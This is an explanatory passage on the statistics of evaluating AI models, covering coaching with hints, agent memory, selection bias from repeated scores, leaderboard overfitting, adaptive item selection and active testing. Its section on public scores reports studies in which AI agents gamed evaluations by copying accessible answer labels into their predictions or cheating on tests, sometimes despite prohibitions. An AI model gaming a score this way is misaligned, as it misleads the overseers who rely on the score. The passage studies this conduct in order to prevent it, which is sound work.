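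In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model 400 problems and moves up the ladder after each failure.

| Strongest help before success | Problems solved | Cumulative score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40% |
| "That is wrong" | 24 | 46% |
| The relevant concept | 32 | 54% |
| The method | 36 | 63% |
| Everything but the last step | 48 | 75% |

Reporting only the final score of 75% would hide that the model solved 48 of the 300 problems after receiving almost the whole solution. Suppose a much weaker model solves 3 of those 48 on its own and 41 with the same hints. Those hints evidently supplied most of what was needed to solve the problems. If the weaker model solves 3 of the 32 concept-level problems on its own and 4 with hints, the stronger model probably had to contribute much more to solve them.

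The evaluator then gives the model a parallel problem for each of the 140 it solved only with help. In a fresh context, the model solves 28 of them (20%), so some of its original failures were probably careless or unlucky. When it first attempts each original problem without help, as many times as it did with hints, and then tries the parallel problem in the same context, it solves 35 (25%), which suggests a small benefit from practice. When it tries the parallel problem in the same context after receiving hints, it solves 70 (50%).

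The hinted model therefore did 25 points better than the one that only practised. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/140 + 0.25 × 0.75/140), or about 5.6 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 14 to 36 points. Some of the help transferred, but the model failed half of the parallel problems even with the hints and its own correct solution still in its context. The evaluator should compare this 50% success rate with the model's success rate on parallel problems after it solves the original without hints, because even a model that knows the method makes mistakes.

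The 25 points may not all come from the hints. The hinted conversation usually ends with a correct solution, which the model can imitate, while the practice conversation may contain only failures. Another arm could show the model a correct worked solution without hints. If the model then solved 50% of the parallel problems, the worked solution would be as good an explanation for the transfer as the hints.

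### Agents that remember earlier items

Many agents save notes or files that they can read later, so a hint on one item can improve their performance on the next. In the DevAI study, hints on at least three tasks included the same instruction to load the data with a particular function from a software library. An agent that saved the first of these hints would have some help on its first attempt at each of the others, even though the evaluator had not yet commented on that task.

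To measure unaided ability, the evaluator must restore the agent's notes, files and stored summaries to their original state before each item. Opening a new conversation is not enough if the agent begins by reading its old notes. Parallel items need the same reset, because if any memory survived it, the fresh-context test would measure the effect of coaching again.

If the claim is about an agent that learns on the job, the evaluator should let it keep its memory between items, put the items in random order, and report first-attempt scores by position. Suppose the score rises from 40% on the first 100 items to 60% on the last 100. An overall average of 50% would depend on the length of the test, because a longer test would give more weight to the agent's later performance. A comparison run that resets the memory before each item shows whether the rise depends on memory. If the score also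 rises when the agent keeps its notes but receives no feedback, at least part of the improvement comes from practice. After the test, the evaluator can freeze the memory and set new items without feedback, some of the same kind and some of a different kind, to see how widely the lessons apply.

Memory also makes the results less certain than they look. A useful hint on the third item may help with dozens of later ones, so the results for 400 items in one sequence are not independent, and the usual standard error will generally be too small. The evaluator should repeat the whole sequence several times, with a new order and an empty memory each time, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between runs.

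## Showing an agent its score round after round

An agent that works on one task for many rounds often sees a score for every version it produces, whether it is training a model to make predictions, speeding up a program or writing software to play a game. Engineers deliberately use this loop to improve prompts and programs, a practice that *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) calls generative optimization. The loop causes problems when someone treats the final score as a measurement.

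The *public score* is the one that the agent or its developer sees while working. The *private score* comes from items that neither sees. Two processes can push the public score above the private one. Selection keeps the version with the highest public score, which is partly luck. Exploitation raises the public score without doing the task, for example by copying the answers.

### How much luck can add

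Suppose an agent writes ten versions of a program that predicts yes-or-no outcomes. Each version has a true accuracy of 81%, and the evaluator scores each one on 200 public items. The standard error of each score is √(0.81 × 0.19/200), or 2.8 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best public score will average about 85.3%, which is 4.3 points above the true accuracy of every version.

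Real versions share much of their code and make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the errors in any two scores have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It falls to 3.0 points at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.4 points at 0.9.

Scoring the chosen version on private items removes this bias, because luck on the public items does not carry over. But you can seldom tell from one run how large the bias was. With 200 private items, the private score itself has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 4-point gap between the public and private scores could easily be chance.

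In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write programs to play games, saved every version, and scored each one on scenarios the agents had never seen. In one game, the best saved version appeared to beat the one the agent finally submitted by a median of 0.05 on their scoring scale. When they chose the best version on half of the scenarios and scored it on the other half, the advantage fell to 0.01, so most of the apparent loss from submitting the wrong version was luck.

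### When the answers are within reach

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could open the file containing the public labels, which are the correct answers. In the pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs to predict income bands from census records, with 600 records for training, 200 public records with labels, and 200 private ones. Each agent had five runs of up to ten rounds. After each round, an automated user reported the public accuracy, mentioned a 95% target, and asked for an improvement.

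In all ten runs, the public score reached 100% while private accuracy averaged about 81%. Choosing the best of ten versions would explain only about 4 points of that 19-point gap. The chance that a program with a true accuracy of 81% would get all 200 public items right is 0.81<sup>200</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−19</sup>. The explanation is in the code, where one program trained an ordinary classifier, then checked whether the evaluation file had a label column and, if so, submitted that column as its predictions.

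The pilot does not show that the repeated scores caused this. GPT-5.4 first exploited the labels in round 1.4 on average across five runs, so in at least three runs it began in the first round, before it had received any score. The instructions also mentioned that the evaluation file contained the labels, and they did not forbid using them.

The main study, AgentPressureBench, covered 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds, again with the public labels in the workspace. A judge model found exploitation in 403 runs (30%). It occurred on every task, and 12 of the 13 agents did it at least once. (The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs, but its rates for each model family fit 403.) GPT models exploited the labels in 61.0% of their runs, mostly by copying them into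 the predictions. Claude models exploited them in 27.3% of runs, mostly by training on the labels.

Human annotators checked the judge on a sample of 214 rounds. It agreed with their majority verdict on 197, missed 15 cases of exploitation and raised two false alarms. This suggests the judge undercounted exploitative rounds. But a run counted as exploitative if the judge flagged any of its 30 rounds, so even rare false alarms could inflate the number of exploitative runs.

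More capable agents exploited the labels more often. Chen and colleagues measured capability by each agent's best private score, and its rank correlation with exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. The 0.77 slightly overstates the relationship because it is the highest value at any round. The thirteen models also come from only four families, so they are not independent cases. However, a run ended when the public score was perfect, so early exploiters had fewer rounds to achieve a good private score. Their measured capability is therefore probably too low, which may hide part of the relationship.

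### Pressure and prohibition

The researchers then varied the tone of the user's messages. They ran each of four agents once on each of three tasks, so each row of the table is based on 12 runs.

| Tone of the user's messages | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly ("Nice improvement") | 25.0% | 19.67 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.17 |
| Insistent, with exclamation marks | 75.0% | 4.08 |
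| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.17 |

Exploitation came more than 15 rounds earlier with insistent messages than with friendly ones. It also occurred in more runs, nine out of 12 compared with three, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 25. Abusive messages partly reversed the trend, with exploitation in five runs out of 12, but chance alone would produce the difference between five and nine about one time in five.

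An explicit prohibition had a larger effect. Under the default instructions, all 12 runs were exploitative. When the prompt described the public labels as part of a held-out test and asked the agent to treat them that way, nine runs were exploitative. When the prompt forbade using the labels for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, only one was. This is good evidence that a prohibition helps, but the 95% interval for one run in 12 (8.3%) extends from 0.2% to 38%, so the true rate of exploitation could be much higher.

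The weaker wording could be read narrowly. On a task of locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the held-out wording and decided not to train on the labels, but then copied them into its submission. It scored 1.00 in public and 0.01 in private. On a Russian text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposed copying the labels despite the explicit prohibition, but dropped the idea after rereading the instructions. Its public and private scores were both 0.97.

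Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) had already described the general problem in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. *In-context reward hacking* occurs when a model in use, with its weights unchanged, pursues an objective in a way that causes harmful side effects. In their example, an agent that must increase engagement on Twitter retrieves its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. They argue that tests on fixed datasets miss such behaviour because it develops only when a model's outputs affect its later inputs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the side effect was damage to the measurement.

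Every arm of AgentPressureBench reported the public score and asked for a better one, so the benchmark cannot show how much exploitation would have occurred without the reports. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback, using programming tasks whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating. Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on one set of these tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the ordinary version from 80% to 83%. The increase in cheating is small compared with the effects of wording that Chen and colleagues found. This comparison and GPT-5.4's exploitation in the first round suggest that accessible answers and a demand for a high score cause most of the exploitation, and that repeated feedback adds to it.

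### Learning hidden labels from scores

Removing the labels from the workspace prevents copying, but every score still reveals something about them. One total score doesn't identify the wrong answers, but many totals together can. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone could use this to climb a competition leaderboard without solving the problem. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no items many times, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. On average, the kept sets agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 100 random submissions on 200 public items, the majority vote would score about 65% on those items and about 50% on the private ones.

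An agent that keeps every small change that raised its score can build up the same kind of advantage, even if nobody intends it. Blum and Hardt therefore designed a leaderboard algorithm, the Ladder, that withholds small differences:

1. Score the new submission on the public items.
2. If it beats the previous best by more than a set margin, record it as the new best and show its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
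3. Otherwise, show the previous best score again.

When a submission falls short, the submitter therefore learns only that it fell short. A second version of the algorithm sets the margin at one standard error of the difference in score between the new submission and the current best. For example, if the two disagree on 20 of 200 items, the new one must be right on at least 13 of the 20 to move up.

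Under attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of items. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log *k*/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. This guarantee covers only the best score on display. In a simulated attack on 4,000 public labels, scores became badly inflated on the ordinary leaderboard but only slightly inflated on the Ladder. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two gave almost the same rankings, but those submissions had overfitted little.

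*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a *reusable holdout* that protects the hidden items. An analyst tries out each idea on open training data, and an algorithm compares the result with that on the hidden set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the algorithm returns a figure with random noise added. The number of questions the hidden set can answer grows exponentially with its size, provided the analyst's ideas do not overfit too often.

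Both methods limit the information that leaves the hidden set. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, summarises the theory in those terms: limiting what earlier analyses reveal controls the bias in later ones. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a formula for this relationship. For *n* independent items marked right or wrong, the average bias is at most

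√(*I*/(2*n*))

where *I* is the information that the choice of version carries about the chance errors in the scores. The unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the agent learns about the hidden labels only from score reports, *I* cannot exceed the information in those reports. An exact score on 200 items has 201 possible values, so ten exact scores carry at most 10 × ln 201, or 53 nats.

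| What determines the final version | Most information it can carry | Highest possible average bias, 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| No scores at all | 0 nats | 0 points |
| Which of ten fixed versions scored best | ln 10 = 2.3 nats | 7.6 points |
| Ten answers of "improved" or "not improved" | 10 × ln 2 = 6.9 nats | 13 points |
| Ten exact scores | 10 × ln 201 = 53 nats | 36 points |

These figures are ceilings, so actual inflation can be lower. For the best of ten fixed versions, the ceiling is 7.6 points, but the inflation in the earlier example was 4.3. The formula still helps an evaluator decide how many items to collect. Keeping the ceiling for ten rounds below 2 points would require about 8,700 public items with one-bit answers, or about 149,000 with exact scores.

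The formula gives no useful protection when the agent can read the labels. Two hundred yes-or-no labels can carry 139 nats of information, which raises the ceiling to 59 points, far above the 19 that Chen and colleagues observed. The formula also does not limit copying. A program that outputs the label column contains no information about any particular label, yet it would score 100% on any set that includes its answers. The formula compares a score on one set with the average score on other sets of the same kind, so it does not apply to a private set without labels.

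### How much agents overfit in practice

Research agents often overfit far less than the theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude-based agents trained models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw scores on a public set but could not open it. Public and private scores stayed close on all eight. When the researchers replaced the numerical score with one bit, "improved" or "not improved", private performance was as good or slightly better on every dataset.

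Bertran and colleagues argue that successful methods are usually short and familiar, so they have little room to encode the quirks of a particular test set. To check this, they compressed each improved method into a description of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the public set. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. They also cite a similar finding from human competition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two famous image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones had largely carried over.

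The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them the public data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the public result was more than 10% better than the private one. Descriptions of up to 128 tokens could not transfer those gains. The reproduction test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints, along with six of the other 64, so an evaluator could use it to look for exploitation. This stress test changed the instructions and the data access together, and some tasks also had smaller public sets or deliberately wrong labels, so it does not show how much each change contributed to the overfitting.

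The size of the public set also matters. Most of the public sets in that study had between 5,000 and 50,000 items. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them, and it had only six models to check its methods against. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the researchers had kept back, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00, so the search had fitted the six models without getting better at predicting a new one.

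Reusing the same test items can worsen an agent's work as well as the measurement of it. Huang and Xiao paused agents partway through writing a game program and continued each session in two copies. One copy kept testing its program on the scenarios it had already used, and the other received new ones. With Claude Fable 5, nine of the twelve pairs finished, and the copy with new scenarios did better in all nine, by an average of 12.4 points. New scenarios had no clear benefit for Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Most Opus 5 programs were already near the maximum score when the sessions split, and some Sonnet 5 copies never used the scenarios available to them.

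### Selection before publication

Developers can also select among versions before submitting one to a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several private variants and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

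To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly ±21 points, so the gap was ordinary noise. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average if their errors were independent. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. The paper also simulates the benefit but reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

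Readers of a leaderboard rarely know how many variants a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead no longer held up. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

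Similarity between models is easy to overestimate. Five fine-tuned versions of one small model had a typical correlation of 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the test items, but only 0.46 when they averaged two benchmark scores, the kind of average that determines rank. The smaller benchmark supplied 9% of the items but 91% of the random variation in that average.

Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was not statistically significant even if its developer had tried only one version. One of the other three leads would stop being significant if the developer had tried three or more versions. Hidden selection was thus a secondary problem on that leaderboard, because chance alone could explain most differences between neighbouring models.

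### Deciding what the agent may see

The evaluator's most important precaution is to keep the agent from accessing the private labels, and preferably the public ones too. Bertran and colleagues enforced this in the testing software rather than relying on instructions. If the agent needs labelled items, the evaluator can provide a separate development set. The evaluator should assign items to the public and private sets at random and score the starting version on both, as with the sets used for tuning a scaffold by hand.

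If the agent must have access to the public labels, the prompt should forbid specific uses of them, and someone should read the code. Telling the agent about the private set may also help. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents memorised the rows that determined its score, and adding one paragraph that disclosed a held-out split stopped this. The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* let agents flag a faulty task for human attention, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

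One-bit feedback is a sensible default for the public score when the agent only needs to know whether a change helped. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, it did not reduce performance. Scoring only every fifth version has a similar effect. It reduces ten exact reports to two, which lowers the upper bound on bias from 36 points to 16 on a set of 200 items. When new items are easy to generate, as in many games, the evaluator can replace the public set while the agent works. None of these measures prevents exploitation if the agent can read the answers to the test items.

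A limit on submissions has to apply to the combined total from everyone working together, not to each account or session. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An agent that can start copies of itself could get around a per-session limit in the same way. For leaderboards, Singh and colleagues recommend a public cap on private variants, such as three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Publishing every score does not remove the luck from the highest one, but it lets readers see how many versions it was chosen from.

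At the end, the agent or developer should nominate one version, and the evaluator should score it once on the private set. The evaluator may score the other versions privately for research, but reporting the best of those scores would reintroduce selection bias. In the example of ten equally good versions, picking the best would inflate the private score by 4.3 points, just as it did the public one. The private set must also be large enough for one run to be informative. At 81% accuracy, 200 items give a 95% margin of error of about 5.4 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes nearly 1,500 items.

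## Letting earlier answers choose the next test items

In *adaptive item selection*, an evaluator uses a model's results so far to choose its next test item, and can do this without showing any results to the model or its developer. This saves money, because most items in a large benchmark provide little information about any one model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined a set of adversarial dialogues on which 67 of 77 models behaved safely more than 95% of the time, so few answers helped to tell those models apart. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that asking a model all 59,254 questions in one medical benchmark would cost about $1,475, and that an adaptive test would cost less than $5. Adaptive selection can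 also make a score more precise for the same number of items, or help a safety tester find a model's weak spots.

When earlier answers determine the next items, the items a model receives may no longer represent the *bank*, the full stock of items. This can bias the estimate even if every item gets a fresh context. Coaching is a separate problem that arises only if items share a context or the agent keeps a memory. In a shared context, the choice of item can act as feedback, because an easier question suggests that the last answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues prevented this by giving each question independently.

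A shared context also undermines the statistics. The usual scoring model assumes that items are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once you know a model's ability, its answer to one item doesn't help predict its answer to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. Ten questions about the same passage would violate the assumption even in separate contexts, since a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong.

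### How a computerised adaptive test works

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. In its two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if *a* = 1 and an 88% chance if *a* = 2.

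Before the test, the evaluator *calibrates* the items, estimating *a* and *b* for each one from the answers of earlier test-takers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) calibrated its items on 102 language models, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used about 3,000. Zheng and colleagues used a bank of 2,815 questions that its owners had calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students.

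The *information* in an item, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), measures how much the answer should narrow the ability estimate. It is largest when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability. With *a* = 1, a matched item provides 0.25 units of information, and an item two units too hard provides 0.105. The estimate's standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so reducing it to 0.3 takes about 45 matched items or 106 of the harder ones. Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its information at the matched point, so an adaptive test favours items that separate models sharply.

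Li and colleagues' test proceeds as follows:

1. Assume an ability of 0, the middle of the scale, and give the item whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. Update the ability estimate from all the answers so far.
3. Calculate the information that each unused item would provide at the new estimate, and pick one at random from the best five.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error falls below a chosen limit, but give at least 30 items and at most 500.

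The random choice in step 3 keeps the test from relying too heavily on one type of item. To update the ability estimate, the evaluator combines the answers with a prior assumption about how abilities are distributed, which keeps the estimate from jumping to infinity after a single right answer. If items have *a* = 1 and the prior is bell-shaped with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a right answer to an item of difficulty 0 raises the estimate to about 0.4. The evaluator then looks for an item near that difficulty. Another right answer raises the estimate to about 0.7, and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.1.

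### Why percent correct stops working

An adaptive test favours the most informative items, which are those a model has an even chance of solving. If the bank has suitable items at every level, raw scores therefore drift towards 50%, as they do in school exams that adjust their difficulty. Models with abilities of 1 and −1 would both score about 50%, although their chances of solving the same item of difficulty 0, with *a* = 1, are 73% and 27%.

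Zheng and colleagues gave 38 models both the full bank and an adaptive test, and their results show part of this drift. The fifteen models that scored between 60% and 75% on the full bank averaged 69.1% there and 63.9% on the adaptive test. The best model, OpenAI's o1, only went from 90.7% to 90.4%. Most items in the bank had a difficulty close to 0 and the hardest was at 1.44, while o1's ability was 2.25, so no item was hard enough to bring its score down to 50%.

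The ability estimate avoids this drift because it accounts for which items the model received. Half marks on hard items give a higher estimate than half marks on easy ones. The selection rule also uses only answers already in the calculation, so choosing items this way needs no further correction as long as the two-parameter model is right and the calibrated values hold for the model under test.

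An ability estimate measures something different from the share of items a model gets right. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. When AI models answer the same items under the two-parameter model, each right answer effectively counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Li and colleagues, whose version also allows for guessing, found two models that both scored 83.3% on a test of common sense but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. A buyer who wants to know how often a model will be right on a particular mix of questions needs a percentage, which the evaluator can calculate by averaging *P* across all items in the bank at the model's estimated ability.

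### Whether old item values fit new models

If every item is half a unit easier for a new model than the item's calibrated difficulty, perhaps because the questions were in the training data, the ability estimate will be about half a unit too high. A model with a true ability of 1 would appear to have an 82% chance of answering an average item correctly, instead of 73%. More items would reduce the standard error without revealing the mistake.

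Dropping one old model from the calibration makes little difference. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) re-estimated item difficulties after removing each of 12 models in turn, and the new values had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. That is a mild test, because the other 11 models stayed the same. Li and colleagues ran a harder test on ARC, a set of science questions, calibrating the items on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and testing 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they divided the models at random. Holding out a whole family of models with a different architecture raised the error only to 0.091. The calibration therefore carried over, with some loss, to models released soon afterwards, but those models are now old, and the experiment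 does not show how well it would hold for models as strong as today's.

Adaptive tests are also limited when a new model is much stronger than the models used for calibration. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test quickly moves the stronger model to these items, then has no basis for choosing among them or for interpreting a success on one. The researchers recommend updating the calibration regularly.

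Calibrating on few models can also cause a selection error like the one that inflates the best of many public scores. Some items look highly discriminating by luck, and the test tends to select them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, divided their models into two halves and picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme values towards the average raised this to 68%. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, even items that kept 68% would supply less than half the expected information, and the true standard error would be almost 50% larger than the reported one.

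As a safeguard, evaluators can also give the model a random sample of items from the bank and compare its score with the percentage that its ability estimate predicts. A score on fifty random items has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so this check will catch only large calibration errors.

### How many items adaptive tests save

Comparing an adaptive test with the full item bank overstates the savings from adaptive selection, because a random sample would also be much shorter than the bank. The comparisons with random selection below are more informative.

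| Study and test | Measure | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues, 50 items per benchmark | Average error in predicting rank on a related benchmark | 8.8 places | 15.2 places |
| Li and colleagues, HellaSwag (5,600 items) | Average error in ability | 0.157 with 41 items | 0.240 with 100 items |
| Zheng and colleagues, simulated test-takers | Items needed for a standard error of 0.316 | 58 | 89 |
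| Spagliardi and colleagues, 6 of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items | Rank correlation with the full test | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Spagliardi and colleagues, 17 of HarmBench's 400 items | Rank correlation with the full test | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Hofmann and colleagues tested saved versions of six models from different points in their training. To separate the effects of the two parts of their method, they also gave random items but scored them with item response theory. With 50 items per benchmark, the scoring alone reduced the rank error from 15.2 places to 11.1, and adaptive selection reduced it further to 8.8. An evaluator can therefore get more than half of the reduction in rank error without adapting the test. Adaptive selection did more to steady the scores from one saved version to the next. It also picked fewer faulty questions, because these tend to discriminate poorly between stronger and weaker models.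 A random set of 100 items from MMLU contained an average of 0.75 items with a wrong answer key, while an adaptive set contained 0.01.

The advantage shrinks if the goal is to estimate percent correct. On HellaSwag, Li and colleagues' 41 adaptive items predicted the full score with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, 48 adaptive items had an average error of 2.3 points, slightly worse than 2.1 for 100 random ones. The method needed roughly half as many items as random selection for the same accuracy, a useful reduction but much smaller than the 99% reduction from the full bank.

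Zheng and colleagues used an average of 37 items per model, or 1.3% of their bank, and report that the adaptive test put all 38 models in the same order as the full one. But about half of the neighbouring pairs differed by less than 0.05 in ability on the full bank, and the stopping rule allowed a standard error of about 0.3, so many of those pairs should have swapped places by chance. The result needs replicating before anyone relies on a 37-item test to rank models of similar ability.

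Adaptive selection helps least on safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested up to 192 models on eight of these benchmarks. On three of them, ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items, but with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, Spagliardi and colleagues found that random selection reached a rank correlation of 0.9 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000. A rank correlation of 0.9 is a modest standard because they calculated it on ten models at a time, and swapping first with second place, third with fourth, and so on would still leave a correlation of 0.94.

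Part of the trouble is that safety may not be a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so items that place models accurately on one scale may be of little use on another, or may rank the models in the opposite order. An evaluator who combines the benchmarks should therefore decide how much each kind of behaviour counts before choosing items by how much information they provide.

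Adaptive tests also have practical drawbacks. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that giving items one after another takes longer than running them in parallel, and that models are harder to compare when each follows its own path through the items. They call for complete logs of those paths. Spagliardi and colleagues offer a simpler alternative, in which the evaluator uses item response theory once to pick a short set of informative items and gives the same set to every model. This cut the number of items by 80–92%, compared with 80–95% for the adaptive test. These ranges exclude HarmBench and SafetyBench, where random selection did as well or better, and AIR-Bench, where both methods cut more than 99% of items. A fixed set suits a public leaderboard better, though developers can tune against it more easily.

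### Correcting a test that looks for failures

A safety tester often wants a sample with more of the items a model is likely to fail than a representative sample would have. If 80% of the items in a bank are easy, with a 2% failure rate, and 20% are hard, with a 30% failure rate, the failure rate for the whole bank is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.6%. If the tester sees where the failures are and draws 90% of the items from the hard group, the raw rate rises to 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30%, or 27.2%, although the model has not changed.

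*Importance weighting* corrects this by multiplying each result by the group's share of the bank divided by its share of the sample. With 1,000 items, the calculation is:

| | Easy items | Hard items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bank | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Items drawn | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 2 | 270 | 272 |
| Weight | 0.8/0.1 = 8 | 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 | |
| Weighted failures | 16 | 60 | 76 |

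The weighted rate is 76 out of 1,000, or 7.6%. This rate describes the bank, and it describes real use only if the bank has the same mix of requests. The 272 failures are still useful to engineers who want examples to fix.

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. The weighted rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for 1,000 items drawn at random from the whole bank. Only 100 easy items represent four fifths of the bank, so one extra failure among them raises the estimate by 0.8 points. *Neyman allocation* is the best design for estimating the overall rate. It draws from each group in proportion to the group's share of the bank multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. In this bank, that means drawing 45% of the items from the hard group, which reduces the standard error to about 0.64 points. Simple random sampling would need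 about 1,700 items to match that.

Neyman allocation requires the tester to know in advance how much the results in each group will vary. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proposes an unbiased method that approximates this allocation for tasks with free-form answers.

### Active testing and items that can never come up

*Active testing* applies the same idea to individual items. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) considers an evaluator who has many questions but can obtain the correct answers to only a few. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts which questions the model under test is likely to do badly on. The evaluator draws those questions more often, so a plain average of the results would make the model look worse than it is.

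Their correction gives each result its own weight. If the bank has *N* items, the evaluator will draw *M* without replacement, and the item drawn at step *m* had probability *q* of being chosen from those that remained, its weight is

*v* = 1 + ((*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1)

Under uniform random sampling, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1), so every weight is 1. On the first of 100 draws from 1,000 items, an item twice as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling gets a weight of 0.55, and one half as likely gets 1.90. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate for the whole bank even if the surrogate is poor, though the estimate is then less precise.

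On text-classification tasks, the method typically reduced the error by 25–50% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked for a model with 70 billion. The method failed in one case where the dataset had many wrong labels, apparently because the surrogate's predictions repeatedly led the evaluator to select those examples. The researchers also devised a way to estimate the error from a single run, but their nominal 95% intervals were right 88% of the time, so a cautious evaluator should widen them. Another version of active testing uses the surrogate's predictions to fill in the missing results. This can save more labels if the surrogate is good, but mistakes in its predictions directly affect the score.

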